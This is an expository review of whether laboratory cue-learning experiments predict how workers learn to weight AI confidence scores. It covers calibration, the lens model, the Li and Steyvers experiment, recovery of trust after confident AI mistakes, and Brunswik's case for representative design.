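# External validity of laboratory cue-learning results for AI-assisted work

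## Cue-learning experiments, AI confidence scores and external validity

Cue-learning experiments are laboratory studies of how people learn to predict something they cannot observe from signals that are only sometimes right. A participant looks at the signals, makes a prediction, learns the true answer and moves on to the next case, often for a hundred cases or more. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s. The results have a new use because many AI systems now show a confidence score beside each output, a number meant to indicate how likely that output is to be correct. A radiologist, fraud analyst or content moderator who works with such a system has to learn how far to trust the score. The experiments resemble that process, but it is unclear whether they model it well, because at work the relevant cases may be few, the true answer may arrive months late or never, and a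 mistake may have serious consequences.

### The standard task

The method is called multiple-cue probability learning. A cue is a piece of information, such as a symptom, that predicts an outcome imperfectly, and the criterion is the true outcome the person is trying to predict. The cues are usually simple visual features. Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, give the examples of a colour that is either red or green and bars of different lengths.

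Todd and Hammond's 1965 experiment, described in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999), shows what one trial looks like. A student at the University of Colorado sees a card with a circle on it. The cues are the size of the circle, the position of a line across it, and the position of a pointer on its rim. The criterion is a number on the back of the card. In the version of the task that matters most here, the student estimates the number, learns the true value, and takes the next card. Nobody explains how the drawing relates to the number, so the student has to work out over many cards how much weight to give each feature.

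Other versions differ mainly in the number of trials and in what the experimenter does with the weights. Peterson, Hammond and Summers, also in 1965, gave 29 nurses 200 trials with three cues. The true weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the nurses saw the right answer immediately after each prediction. After the hundredth trial, the experimenters reversed the weights and changed nothing else.

The method goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley who held that perception and judgment always work from unreliable signs. In 1951, Brunswik and Herma placed the heavier of two objects more often in one hand than in the other, at odds of 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, and tested whether this affected how heavy the objects felt. Jan Smedslund, a Norwegian psychologist, ran the first study with several cues in 1955. In a 2004 interview in Psykologtidsskriftet, *Begreper som nokler*, Smedslund recalled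 being motivated by an interest in clinical intuition and in how people learn to use many probable signs of something they cannot see. Brunswik (1956) then devoted a chapter to probabilistic cue learning. Kenneth Hammond and students in the United States, and Mats Björkman and Berndt Brehmer in Sweden, later ran the large research programmes. By 1999, Holzworth's search had found 315 references.

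### An AI confidence score as one more cue

An AI confidence score fits the definition of a cue because it predicts, imperfectly, whether an output is right. A worker has to decide how much weight to give the score relative to other cues, such as the look of a scan, the history of an account or the tone of a post.

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants watched one second of moving coloured dots on each trial, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the score related to correctness.

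That relation is what "learning what a score is worth" means: acquiring a private conversion table from the number on the screen to the chance that the output is right. Li and Steyvers describe the table with two quantities:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the displayed score

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The term b is baseline trust, or willingness to believe the system whatever the score, and w is sensitivity to differences between scores. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 believes every score as displayed. Someone with b = −1 and w = 1 reads a displayed 80% as about 60%. Someone with w = 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative w trusts the system less when the score is higher.

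Different systems can calculate the same confidence score in quite different ways. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a logistic regression yields a probability directly, a random forest can use the share of its decision trees that vote for an answer, and a neural network usually derives the score from its output layer. Language models add further methods, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, divide into implicit and explicit. Implicit measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, tend to track correctness more closely than explicit ones, in which the model writes out a figure like "70% sure". An 80% score therefore doesn't imply the same accuracy in every system. A worker has to learn what it means for a particular system, and that experience may not carry over to another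 product.

Cue-learning results apply most directly to AI tools that display a confidence score, but many users never see one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, point out that a language model's internal confidence does not usually appear in the text users read, so people have to judge from the wording. For tools that do display a score, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people accepted recommendations, including wrong ones, more readily when the confidence shown was high.

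### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If calibration is perfect, outputs scored 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination, which psychologists often call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The table shows three invented systems, each of which gets 70 of 100 outputs right.

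| System | Score displayed | Share actually right | Average calibration error | Chance that a right output outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 outputs | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 outputs; 50% on the other 50 | 90%; 50% | 0 | 0.74 |
| C | 99% on 50 outputs; 80% on the other 50 | 90%; 50% | 0.195 | 0.74 |

The fourth column is the gap between score and accuracy, averaged over all outputs. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance.

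System A is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help a worker decide which outputs to check. System B is also perfectly calibrated, and a worker who checks only the 50 outputs scored 50% will see 25 of the 30 wrong ones. System C is badly overconfident but sorts outputs exactly as well as B. C could be as useful as B to a worker who learned that its "80%" means an even chance of being right. In the equation above, that worker's b would be about −0.95 and w about 0.68.

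Experience with outcomes can therefore make up for poor calibration but not for poor discrimination. However much people practice with system A, they will not learn which of its outputs are wrong. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that engineers can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but typically have to change the model or its training to improve discrimination.

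A worker could learn what C's scores mean through outcome feedback or task information. Outcome feedback, which participants get in the standard task, is being told the true outcome after a judgment. Task information is a direct statement of how cues relate to the criterion. For an AI system, that could be a printed table of accuracy by confidence band, and a worker who had it would not need to infer anything from cases. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, distinguish both from cognitive feedback, which is information about the person's own habits of judgment, such as the weight they have been giving to each cue.

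The standard task leaves out selective feedback, which occurs in workplaces when people learn the outcomes of only some cases, usually depending on the decisions they made. Suppose a clinician orders biopsies only when system C displays 99%. Nine in ten biopsies confirm the system's prediction, so the clinician learns roughly how accurate the system is when it displays 99%. The clinician gets no results for the cases at 80%, so the much larger error there stays hidden.

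### The lens model equation

Researchers in this tradition measure success by achievement, the correlation between a person's judgments and the true outcomes. In Hammond's 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their Rorschach inkblot responses. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) reports a median achievement of 0.47 against the patients' scores on a standard test.

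A low figure like that could have several causes. The inkblots may say little about IQ, or the clinicians may weight them wrongly, or they may weight them differently from one patient to the next. Brunswik's lens model keeps these apart. It places the cues in the middle, like a lens, with the criterion on one side and the judgment on the other, and describes the relations on each side separately. Statisticians fit one linear model that predicts the criterion from the cues and a second that predicts the person's judgments from the same cues. In its simple form the resulting equation is

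achievement = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>

R<sub>e</sub> is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best linear combination of the cues tracks the criterion. G, or matching, is the correlation between the two models' predictions, which is high when the person weights the cues as the environment does. R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the person applies the same weights from case to case. The full equation adds a term for anything both linear models miss, such as a cue the researcher left out. The simple form holds when the two models' errors are uncorrelated.

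In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection of 259 task environments, mean matching was 0.81, mean predictability 0.79 and mean consistency 0.80. Each value is fairly high, but their product is only 0.51. Mean achievement was slightly higher, at 0.55, partly because of the extra term and partly because a product of averages is not the average of the products. Even a person with perfect matching and consistency could not have exceeded 0.79 by using those cues linearly.

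Suppose an analyst's own cues have a predictability of 0.60, and adding an AI score raises it to 0.80. With matching and consistency both at 0.90, achievement rises from 0.49 to 0.65. But the analyst has to learn how to weight the new cue, which in this framework is mostly a matter of matching (G). If matching drops to 0.68 during that learning, achievement is back at 0.49, the same as without the score.

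The system's confidence also interacts with the worker's own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment between the two makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently. Li and Steyvers deliberately excluded the worker's own confidence from their study, and they list this as one of the study's limitations.

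### External validity and three claims that might transfer

External validity is how far a finding holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1957, and *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) traces it to the influence of Brunswik, whose representative design called for sampling experimental cases so that they keep the statistical properties of the target setting. The paper also separates two kinds of inference: generalizability, to the population from which the sample came, and transportability, to a different population. Using cue-learning results to predict what radiologists will do requires transportability, because the undergraduates and online volunteers were not a sample of radiologists and the card with the circle was not taken from a sample of scans.

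Whether a laboratory result generalizes depends heavily on the specific claim. The least demanding claim is about the direction of an effect, for instance that people who receive outcomes get better at using a confidence score. A claim about size is that they will improve about as much as in the laboratory, where participants in Li and Steyvers's standard condition went from 62% to 86% correct. A claim about speed is that the improvement will take about as much experience, which was 50 trials in that study.

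Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, explain why the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to hold outside the laboratory. For the direction to hold, the effect must have the same direction across its range, and no difference between laboratory and field can reverse it. For the size to hold, the effect must also meet two demanding conditions. It must be proportional to its cause and independent of everything else that differs between the settings. They were writing about experimental economics, where they argue that most studies were meant to establish only direction.

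The speed of learning depends on how many outcomes a person needs to see and how long they take to collect, which laboratory experiments do not separate. Li and Steyvers's participants finished the study in a median of about nine minutes. A worker who learns the truth about one relevant case a week would need almost a year to see 50 outcomes, and would have to remember the early ones. The number of outcomes needed also depends on what the worker has to learn. For example, system C's "99%" outputs are wrong one time in ten, so a worker must see 29 of them with outcomes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

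Different decisions depend on different claims. A hospital choosing whether to send outcomes back to its clinicians needs to know little more than the direction of the effect. To judge whether the benefit justifies the cost, it needs to know the size of the effect, and to set a period of supervised use for new staff, it needs to know how quickly people learn.

### The disputed features of the laboratory task

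Four features of the standard task are the usual grounds for doubting that its results transfer.

Experimenters prefer abstract cues such as circles and pointers because participants have no prior opinions about them, which makes the learning easy to isolate. Workers already have opinions about their cases and about what "90%" ought to mean, and they usually have some way of checking the output. An artificial cue can also be unrealistically good, which surely makes its relation to correctness easier to spot. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, an ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time from the score alone. The distributions they used imply that a right answer outscored a wrong one in more than 99% of pairs. Steyvers and Peters report 78% and 83% on the same measure for two older language models, GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4.1 mini.

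Participants in cue-learning experiments complete many trials in quick succession. In the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, they made 88 judgments on average, all with the same cues and criterion. A professional may handle far more cases than that in a month, but only a fraction will involve the AI system, and even fewer will fall in the confidence band in question.

In the standard task, participants see the true answer within seconds of every prediction, whatever they decided. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the true answer comes late or not at all, but their experiment did not test this.

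Finally, the stakes are low. Li and Steyvers paid a flat $1.25 plus one cent for each correct answer, up to 50 cents. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. People with more to lose might attend more closely to the score, but they might also become cautious and check or escalate every case without a very high score. Where feedback is selective, that caution would change which outcomes they see.

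## Laboratory experiments on abstract cues and AI confidence

How well people learn from outcome feedback depends heavily on the shape of the relation between cue and criterion, as two studies show. Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981) asked participants to predict a number from three numerical cues. After 200 trials, average achievement was 0.21, although the best possible use of the cues would have produced 0.94. In a task used by Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), the highest possible achievement was 0.80, and participants passed 0.70 after only 60 trials. Klayman (1983) gives both sets of figures in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*.

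### Straight and curved relations

Noise cannot explain the gap, because participants did better on the noisier task. Random error made up 12% of the variation in Hoffman's criterion. In Brehmer and Kuylenstierna's task, a ceiling of 0.80 means that the cues left 36% of the variation unexplained. What made Hoffman's task hard was its rule:

criterion = 0.8 sin(x<sub>1</sub>) + 0.4 sin(x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.2 sin(x<sub>3</sub>) + random error

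A sine curve goes up, comes down and goes up again, so a higher cue value sometimes means a higher criterion and sometimes a lower one. In the easier task, according to Klayman, there were two cues and the criterion rose in a straight line with each. (The abstract in Holzworth's bibliography describes the 1978 experiments as having a single cue, so the tasks may have differed in that respect too.)

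Hoffman's participants learned the curved rule when a computer display showed them the characteristics of the task alongside those of their own responses, which combines task information with cognitive feedback. They did not learn it from outcomes alone, regardless of whether they chose the order of cases themselves or whether the cues varied systematically or at random.

People can learn to use several cues when the cues are linearly related to the outcome. In another 1965 experiment, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues, and achievement reached about 0.73 out of a possible 0.83. The ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and participants used about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. They had the cues in the right order of importance after 40 trials, but they gave the best cue too little weight and the worst too much.

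How quickly people learn a relation depends on its direction as well as on whether it is linear. *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs* reviewed single-cue experiments and found that people learn rising relations faster than falling ones, and falling ones faster than relations that change direction. Unless the instructions suggest otherwise, people start by assuming that the criterion rises with the cue. Labels can strengthen or weaken that assumption. If the cue is called "price" and the criterion "quality", people expect quality to rise with price, and they do worse when the experimenter has made it fall, although they gradually adjust.

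A confidence score has an informative label. Anyone who reads "90% confident" already expects a higher score to mean that the answer is more likely to be correct, and for a usable score that expectation is right. This should make outcome feedback more effective. In Adelman's 1981 experiment with 60 students, outcome feedback worked as well as cognitive feedback when the labels matched the true relations, and worse when the labels carried no information. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports a related result from three experiments with categorical cues, in which additional feedback helped if it let participants infer each cue's direction.

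The same assumption can make people appear to have learned when they haven't. Alm and Brehmer (1982) asked 48 students to report their hypotheses while they worked on either a random task or one in which the cue correlated 0.40 with the criterion. The students behaved similarly in both. Alm and Brehmer suspected that people may not learn weak cues at all, and that they score above chance because they apply a straight-line rule to everything. If so, a worker may appear to use a weak confidence score sensibly from the first day, but would use a useless score the same way.

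Klayman thought the standard task underestimated people, and tested this by having them find the cues themselves. Twelve students spent about ten hours over seven days predicting where a moving point would stop on a screen full of shapes. Six cues determined the answer, and the display directly identified only two. Predictions improved until at least the sixth day, mainly because students kept discovering valid cues. Six students also wrote daily hints for an imaginary beginner. The hints almost always gave a direction, such as "the bigger it is, the sooner it stops", and seldom a quantity. The study was small, but it suggests a problem for confidence scores. Users can learn that outputs scored 90% are better than outputs scored 80% much more easily than they can learn that "80%" from a particular system means an even chance of being correct.

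### Four ways of mapping confidence to accuracy

Li and Steyvers tested directly whether people can learn what a particular system's scores mean. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of four versions of the AI. Every version was right half the time, and only the scores differed. The typical scores in the table are medians before rounding, calculated from the distributions Li and Steyvers used.

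| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Systematic overconfidence did little lasting harm. In the first ten trials, participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 92% of its right answers and 19% of its wrong ones, almost the same as the 18% in the standard version. This is good evidence that people can correct for a confidence score that is consistently too high, at least when the scores separate right from wrong answers this cleanly.

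Even in the standard version, the scores were far from calibrated. The distributions imply that an output scored 60% was right about 96% of the time and one scored 40% only about 4% of the time. In the overconfident version, an output scored 80% was right about 95% of the time and one scored 70% only about a quarter of the time. Participants therefore only had to learn the cut-off above which to say "correct", not how often outputs with each score were right. A worker using system C from the previous section, whose outputs are right 90% of the time when scored 99% and 50% of the time when scored 80%, has to learn two intermediate probabilities and then decide what to do about each.

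Participants also did oddly badly at first in the standard version. Someone who said "correct" whenever the score was above 50% would have been right about 97% of the time from the first trial, yet participants managed 62%. Perhaps they were trying to judge the dots, which were uninformative. The model's estimates below suggest that they also started with very different ideas about the score. Since the score needed no correction in this version, much of the improvement must have come from learning to use it at all.

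The reversed version was much harder. Early accuracy was 42%, below chance, which shows that people were following the score in the wrong direction. The later average of 69% combines people who worked out the reversal with people who didn't. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who was right on 60% or fewer of trials 31 to 50 as a non-learner. Non-learners made up 44% of the reversed group, compared with less than 15% in the other three versions. If the groups were of equal size, 44% is about 22 of 50 people, with a confidence interval of roughly 30% to 58%.

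By the end, the non-learners' judgments barely varied with the score, so they had apparently noticed that it was misleading without discovering that they could use it in reverse. This fits the earlier finding that people learn negative relations slowly. Those experiments also suggest a remedy. Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978) gave 60 students two cues that both ran in the negative direction, and found that students could use a negative rule immediately if they received thorough instructions about it.

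### The model and one worked update

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the log-odds equation from the previous section, in which b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. What they add is a rule for changing b and w after each outcome. Let c be the displayed score and v the accuracy that the person perceives at that score. Let g be 1 if the AI turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and the updates are

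new b = b + learning rate × (g − v)

new w = w + learning rate × (g − v) × log-odds of c

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe conditioning in animals. People change their minds in proportion to how surprised they are. The second line makes sensitivity change more when the score was extreme.

Suppose a worker starts with the average values that Li and Steyvers estimated for their participants, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and the AI gives an answer with 90% confidence.

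1. The log-odds of 90% are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.
2. The log-odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which corresponds to about 89%.
3. The answer is wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
4. Assume a learning rate of 0.18 for both parameters. Baseline trust falls by 0.16, to 0.44.
5. Sensitivity falls by 0.16 × 2.20 = 0.35, to 0.34.
6. At the next score of 90%, the log-odds are 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.20 = 1.18, or about 76%.

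One confident mistake has lowered the worker's trust at that score by 13 percentage points. A right answer would have raised it by only about one point, because the worker was expecting it. After the mistake, trust returns to its earlier level only after six right answers in a row at 90%. The speed in this example is only illustrative, because the learning rate is the value on which Li and Steyvers centred their prior assumptions, before they fitted their model to any data.

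Because the update lowered w, the worker now trusts low scores more than before. Perceived accuracy at a displayed score of 10% rises from about 29% to about 43%. The model uses only two numbers to describe how the worker converts displayed scores into perceived accuracy, so an outcome at one score changes beliefs about every other score. If people learn this way, they can form expectations about confidence bands they have hardly seen, but a few unusual errors can also distort their view of bands where nothing has gone wrong. Li and Steyvers did not directly test whether people learn this way, and someone who keeps a separate impression of each band would behave differently.

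Over 50 trials, the fitted parameters moved in the expected directions. Sensitivity rose from around 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three versions where higher scores meant higher accuracy. Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident AI. Together, these parameters give a cut-off, the score at which a person thinks the AI is as likely to be right as wrong. Based on the average starting values, the cut-off was roughly 30%. By the end, it was about 66% for the overconfident AI, where the ideal was 75%, and about 29% for the underconfident AI, where the ideal was 25%.

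In the reversed version, both groups started with positive average sensitivity, but the learners ended with an average of −2.15 and the non-learners with 0.01. The learners' sensitivity changed much faster, especially after wrong answers, when their estimated learning rate was 0.50, compared with 0.015 for non-learners. Baseline trust changed at similar rates in the two groups. The model does not explain why one person's sensitivity should change thirty times as fast as another's.

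The model fits respectably, predicting 75% of individual choices, but Li and Steyvers compare it with guessing, at 50%, and not with a different learning rule, so other explanations remain possible. They also estimated separate learning rates for each version of the AI and for right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed at a rate of 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones, while with the underconfident AI the rates were 0.14 and 0.51. They take this to mean that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's bias. They may be right, but this limits what the model can forecast, because nobody can know which rates apply to a new system before watching people use it. Starting values also varied widely. Initial sensitivity had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.8, which would put about a third of people below zero if the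 values were normally distributed.

### What made the task easy

Participants had only the score to go on, whereas a clinician or moderator usually has some evidence of their own while learning how useful the score is. Lindberg and Brehmer (1980) studied a similar situation, in which 36 students who already knew how one cue worked learned a second. They learned better if both cues had the same kind of relation to the criterion and worse if the kinds differed. Lindberg and Brehmer concluded that one cannot extrapolate directly from tasks with one cue to tasks with several. An ordinary confidence score should therefore be easier to learn at work, since workers would expect both the score and their own evidence to be positively related to accuracy. Their own evidence might also help some of the people who failed with the reversed score, because they would see that low-scored outputs often looked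 right. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well people would learn a reversed score at work.

The speed of learning in the experiment depended on the AI being wrong half the time, an error rate that few employers would tolerate. Participants saw about 25 right and 25 wrong answers in 50 trials, whereas a system that is right 95% of the time would take about 500 cases to produce 25 errors. Its users would also have less reason to study the confidence score, since accepting every answer would already make them right 95% of the time. In the experiment, accepting every answer would have made participants right only 50% of the time, and any improvement had to come from the score.

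The size of the improvement depends on how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the AI's scores separated them only as well as those of the two language models in the previous section, at 78% and 83%. If the AI were right half the time and its scores followed the same kind of bell-shaped distributions as in the experiment, even an ideal observer would reach only about 71% to 75%, instead of 97%, so nobody could improve from 62% to 86%. Progress would probably be slower too, because a sound rule would fail in more than a quarter of cases, and learners in the older experiments often responded to random variation by inventing more complicated rules. Kuylenstierna and Brehmer (1981) saw this in 32 high-school students, who did not realise that a straight line was the best rule available.

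Weak cues can also lead people to overreact. Brehmer (1976) compared two cues, which correlated 0.98 and 0.56 with the criterion. With the weaker cue, participants' predictions changed more steeply than the relation justified. Gray (1979) also found exaggerated responses among 44 students, but the exaggeration did not increase as the cue got weaker, so it is uncertain how much noise worsens the problem. A worker might similarly treat the difference between 70% and 90% AI confidence as decisive when answers at those two levels differ only slightly in accuracy.

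Immediate feedback is built into the model, which updates b and w only when an outcome arrives. If the outcome arrives weeks later, the update requires the person to remember both the score and what they had expected. Li and Steyvers also ran everything in a single session, so they could not see whether the learning lasted overnight.

People seem able to learn from outcomes how to use a rising score without these conveniences. The older experiments with straight-line relations found the same thing with several cues and much more noise, although they too gave the outcome after every trial. The difficulty with reversed relations also appears across many different materials. The figures of 50 trials and 86% accuracy are specific to this AI. Testing whether any of the learning would occur without prompt outcomes requires experiments that withhold or delay them. Brehmer himself had become deeply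 pessimistic about learning from experience by 1980.

### Recovery after confident mistakes

An earlier experiment with AI confidence, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), gave a gloomier impression. Participants played 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round they saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned whether they were right. The questions had fictional premises because participants in a pilot had looked up the answers to real ones.

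In one group, the AI's confidence matched its accuracy throughout. In a second group, it did so for ten rounds, then the AI gave five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and its confidence matched its accuracy again for the remaining 45 rounds. The first group bet an average of 7 cents and made correct judgments 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% in the second. In a separate analysis comparing each person's bets before and after the mistakes, the drop was 1.4 cents. A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence instead, which was less harmful. After the five unusual rounds, participants earned about 5.2 cents a round in the group with no mistakes, 4.2 in the group with underconfident answers and 4.0 in the group with confident mistakes.

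A follow-up varied the number of confident mistakes from none to nine. A single mistake had no statistically detectable effect on bets. The table shows the results for rounds up to 40 and for later rounds.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgments, to round 40 | Correct judgments, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
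| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or nine mistakes, people got better again at telling when the AI was right, but they hardly raised their bets. The authors measured trust by the bets and concluded that it recovered very slowly, but the bets reflect caution as well as belief. Wins and losses were equal, so anyone who was right more than half the time would have earned most on average by staking the full 10 cents every round. Even the people who saw no mistakes staked less than 7 cents. Armelius and Armelius (1976) similarly found, in a cue-learning task with 50 students, that confidence followed how well the students thought they were doing, not how well they were actually doing.

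The later results of Li and Steyvers qualify the 2023 finding more than they contradict it. Their participants saw confident mistakes throughout the overconfident version and still reached 87% accuracy, but they did not have to risk money on each judgment. Both experiments show that people can recover the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not whether they then act on it, which at work would mean accepting a sound output without checking it again.

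The learning rule does not fit the bets well. With the values from the worked example, five wrong answers in a row at 90% would lower perceived accuracy at that score from 89% to about 26%, and ten right answers would restore it. In the betting game, stakes were still low after 25 or more well-behaved rounds. The comparison is rough, because the right answers in those rounds never had a score above 85%, and about three in ten answers were wrong. Still, the rule treats every surprise alike, so it cannot represent a lasting suspicion that the system might fail again. That suspicion could be reasonable, because the system had already changed once without warning.

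The mistrust also spread to types of question on which the AI had not made confident mistakes. In another version of the game, the AI made such mistakes only on mathematics questions or only on trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so people did distinguish between the two, but more than half of the effect carried over. If someone uses an AI tool for several kinds of case, a run of errors in one kind could reduce their reliance on it in all of them.

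In older experiments, too, people adjusted slowly when the meaning of cues changed. The 29 nurses in the study by Peterson, Hammond and Summers ranked the three cues correctly within the first 20 trials. When the experimenters reversed the weights halfway through, the nurses did not get the new order right until the third block of 20 trials, so relearning took more than twice as long as learning. Practice with change may help people adapt. Castellan and Swaine (1977) changed the validity of the cues on each of five consecutive days, and their 27 participants adapted faster as the days went on. Workers whose AI supplier updates the model may face a similar task, but they would see fewer outcomes and might not know that anything had changed.

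Dhuliawala and colleagues were cautious about generalising their result. They point out that people use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Participants in their game saw the AI's answers one after another, for an average of under seven minutes. The game's payoffs were also symmetrical, whereas in cancer screening a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. A clinician who kept double-checking a system after five confident mistakes might therefore be right to do so, even where a player in the game would lose money by doing the same.

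## Theoretical arguments about generalising from the laboratory

Li and Steyvers chose how often their AI would be wrong, which scores it would display and what else participants could see, rather than taking these properties from any system in use. Egon Brunswik would have considered this a serious flaw. His argument, the oldest for doubting that laboratory results on cue learning apply elsewhere, concerns the choice of cases more than the choice of participants.

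### Brunswik's case for representative design

Brunswik assumed that people's ways of judging are adapted to their environments. Cues in those environments are correlated, so when one is missing or unreliable, people can use another. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge deciding on bail, who may consider a defendant's age when there is no information about community ties. Brunswik called this substitution vicarious functioning and thought psychologists should make it a main object of study.

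Brunswik objected that standard experimental methods remove the natural correlations between cues. In a factorial design, every value of one cue appears equally often with every value of the others, which makes the cues independent and can produce cases that could not exist. A factorial experiment on AI assistance might pair high and low confidence scores equally often with sharp and blurred scans. In a real clinic, blurred scans would probably get lower scores, so a radiologist could use either the blur or the score to anticipate an error. Brunswik worried that people faced with unnatural combinations may judge differently from how they normally do.

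He also accused psychologists of a double standard, because they worried about whether their participants represented other people but generalised freely to situations they had not sampled. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, likewise argues that valid generalisation requires representative samples of both people and situations. Recruiting radiologists instead of students would therefore not be enough if the scans were still unrepresentative.

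Brunswik's remedy was to draw cases at random from the population to which the results should apply. In 1944, he had an experimenter follow a student through her daily life for four weeks. At random moments, the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of the object she was looking at, then measured it. From 180 estimates, Brunswik could generalise about the objects she normally encountered, although he had studied only one person.

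Few researchers have the resources to work like this, as Brunswik admitted. Kenneth Hammond proposed a less demanding version, in which researchers invent the cases but copy the statistical properties of the real setting. For a study of 21 highway engineers, Hammond and colleagues took the properties of 40 highways from official records and videotapes, including how strongly features such as lane width predicted accidents. An equivalent study of an AI tool would copy the tool's error rate, the spread of its scores, and the correlation between those scores and the evidence that workers can see for themselves.

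Someone still has to define the population, which for an AI tool could be last year's cases, the cases at one hospital, or the cases that will arrive after the supplier's next update. Brunswik conceded that he had not precisely defined the population in his 1944 study, and Dhami and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

Another objection is that representative samples may contain too few informative cases. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999) asked people to pick the most profitable of four companies, to find out which of eight strategies they used. With randomly drawn companies, two strategies made the same prediction 92% of the time on average, so people's choices gave little evidence of which one they were using. With specially selected companies, agreement fell to 50% and the strategies could be told apart. However, the average share of choices that the strategies predicted also fell, from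 81% to 51%, so testing only the selected cases would have made every strategy look much worse than it was on ordinary ones.

Dhami and colleagues conclude that researchers need both methods, using selected cases to compare theories and representative ones to measure how well people do in their own environment. Combining the two also makes sense for studying AI errors. A random sample of an accurate system's outputs would contain too few errors to study how people respond to them. Researchers can study those responses in an experiment with many more errors, but the results would not show how well people do in ordinary work.

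### How often Brunswik's followers sampled representatively

Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies by researchers who cited Brunswik or his school. All were policy-capturing studies, in which researchers infer from a person's judgments how much weight that person gives each cue.

| Type of case | How researchers obtained the cases | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Random sampling | 12 |
| Real | Non-random sampling | 7 |
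| Real | Every case in the population | 1 |
| Real | Not reported | 12 |
| Hypothetical | Factorial combination of cues | 33 |
| Hypothetical | Combination that represented the real setting | 3 |
| Hypothetical | Neither factorial nor representative | 1 |
| Hypothetical | Not reported | 5 |

Only 23 of the 74 studies reported a method that Brunswik or Hammond would have accepted as representative, even counting the seven non-random samples, which Brunswik thought primitive. None of the 33 factorial studies removed unrealistic cases, though this would have been easy. Researchers outside the Brunswikian tradition did slightly better with hypothetical cases, using representative combinations in 7 of 56 studies, compared with 3 of 42 for the Brunswikians.

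The review excluded studies of learning, so these figures do not cover cue-learning experiments. The proportion is unlikely to be higher in those experiments, because a card showing a circle and a pointer does not belong to any population of cases that people meet at work.

### Where sampling changed the results

This poor record matters only if representative sampling makes a difference. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's use of cues in representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them showed differences.

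The most relevant experiment is Hammond and Stewart's 1974 study, which trained students to estimate foreign investment in invented countries from two cues. All eight students who then judged cases like those in their training used a straight-line rule, while five of the eight who judged a factorial set used a curved rule. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that people may apply what they have learned in a different way when the mix of cases changes.

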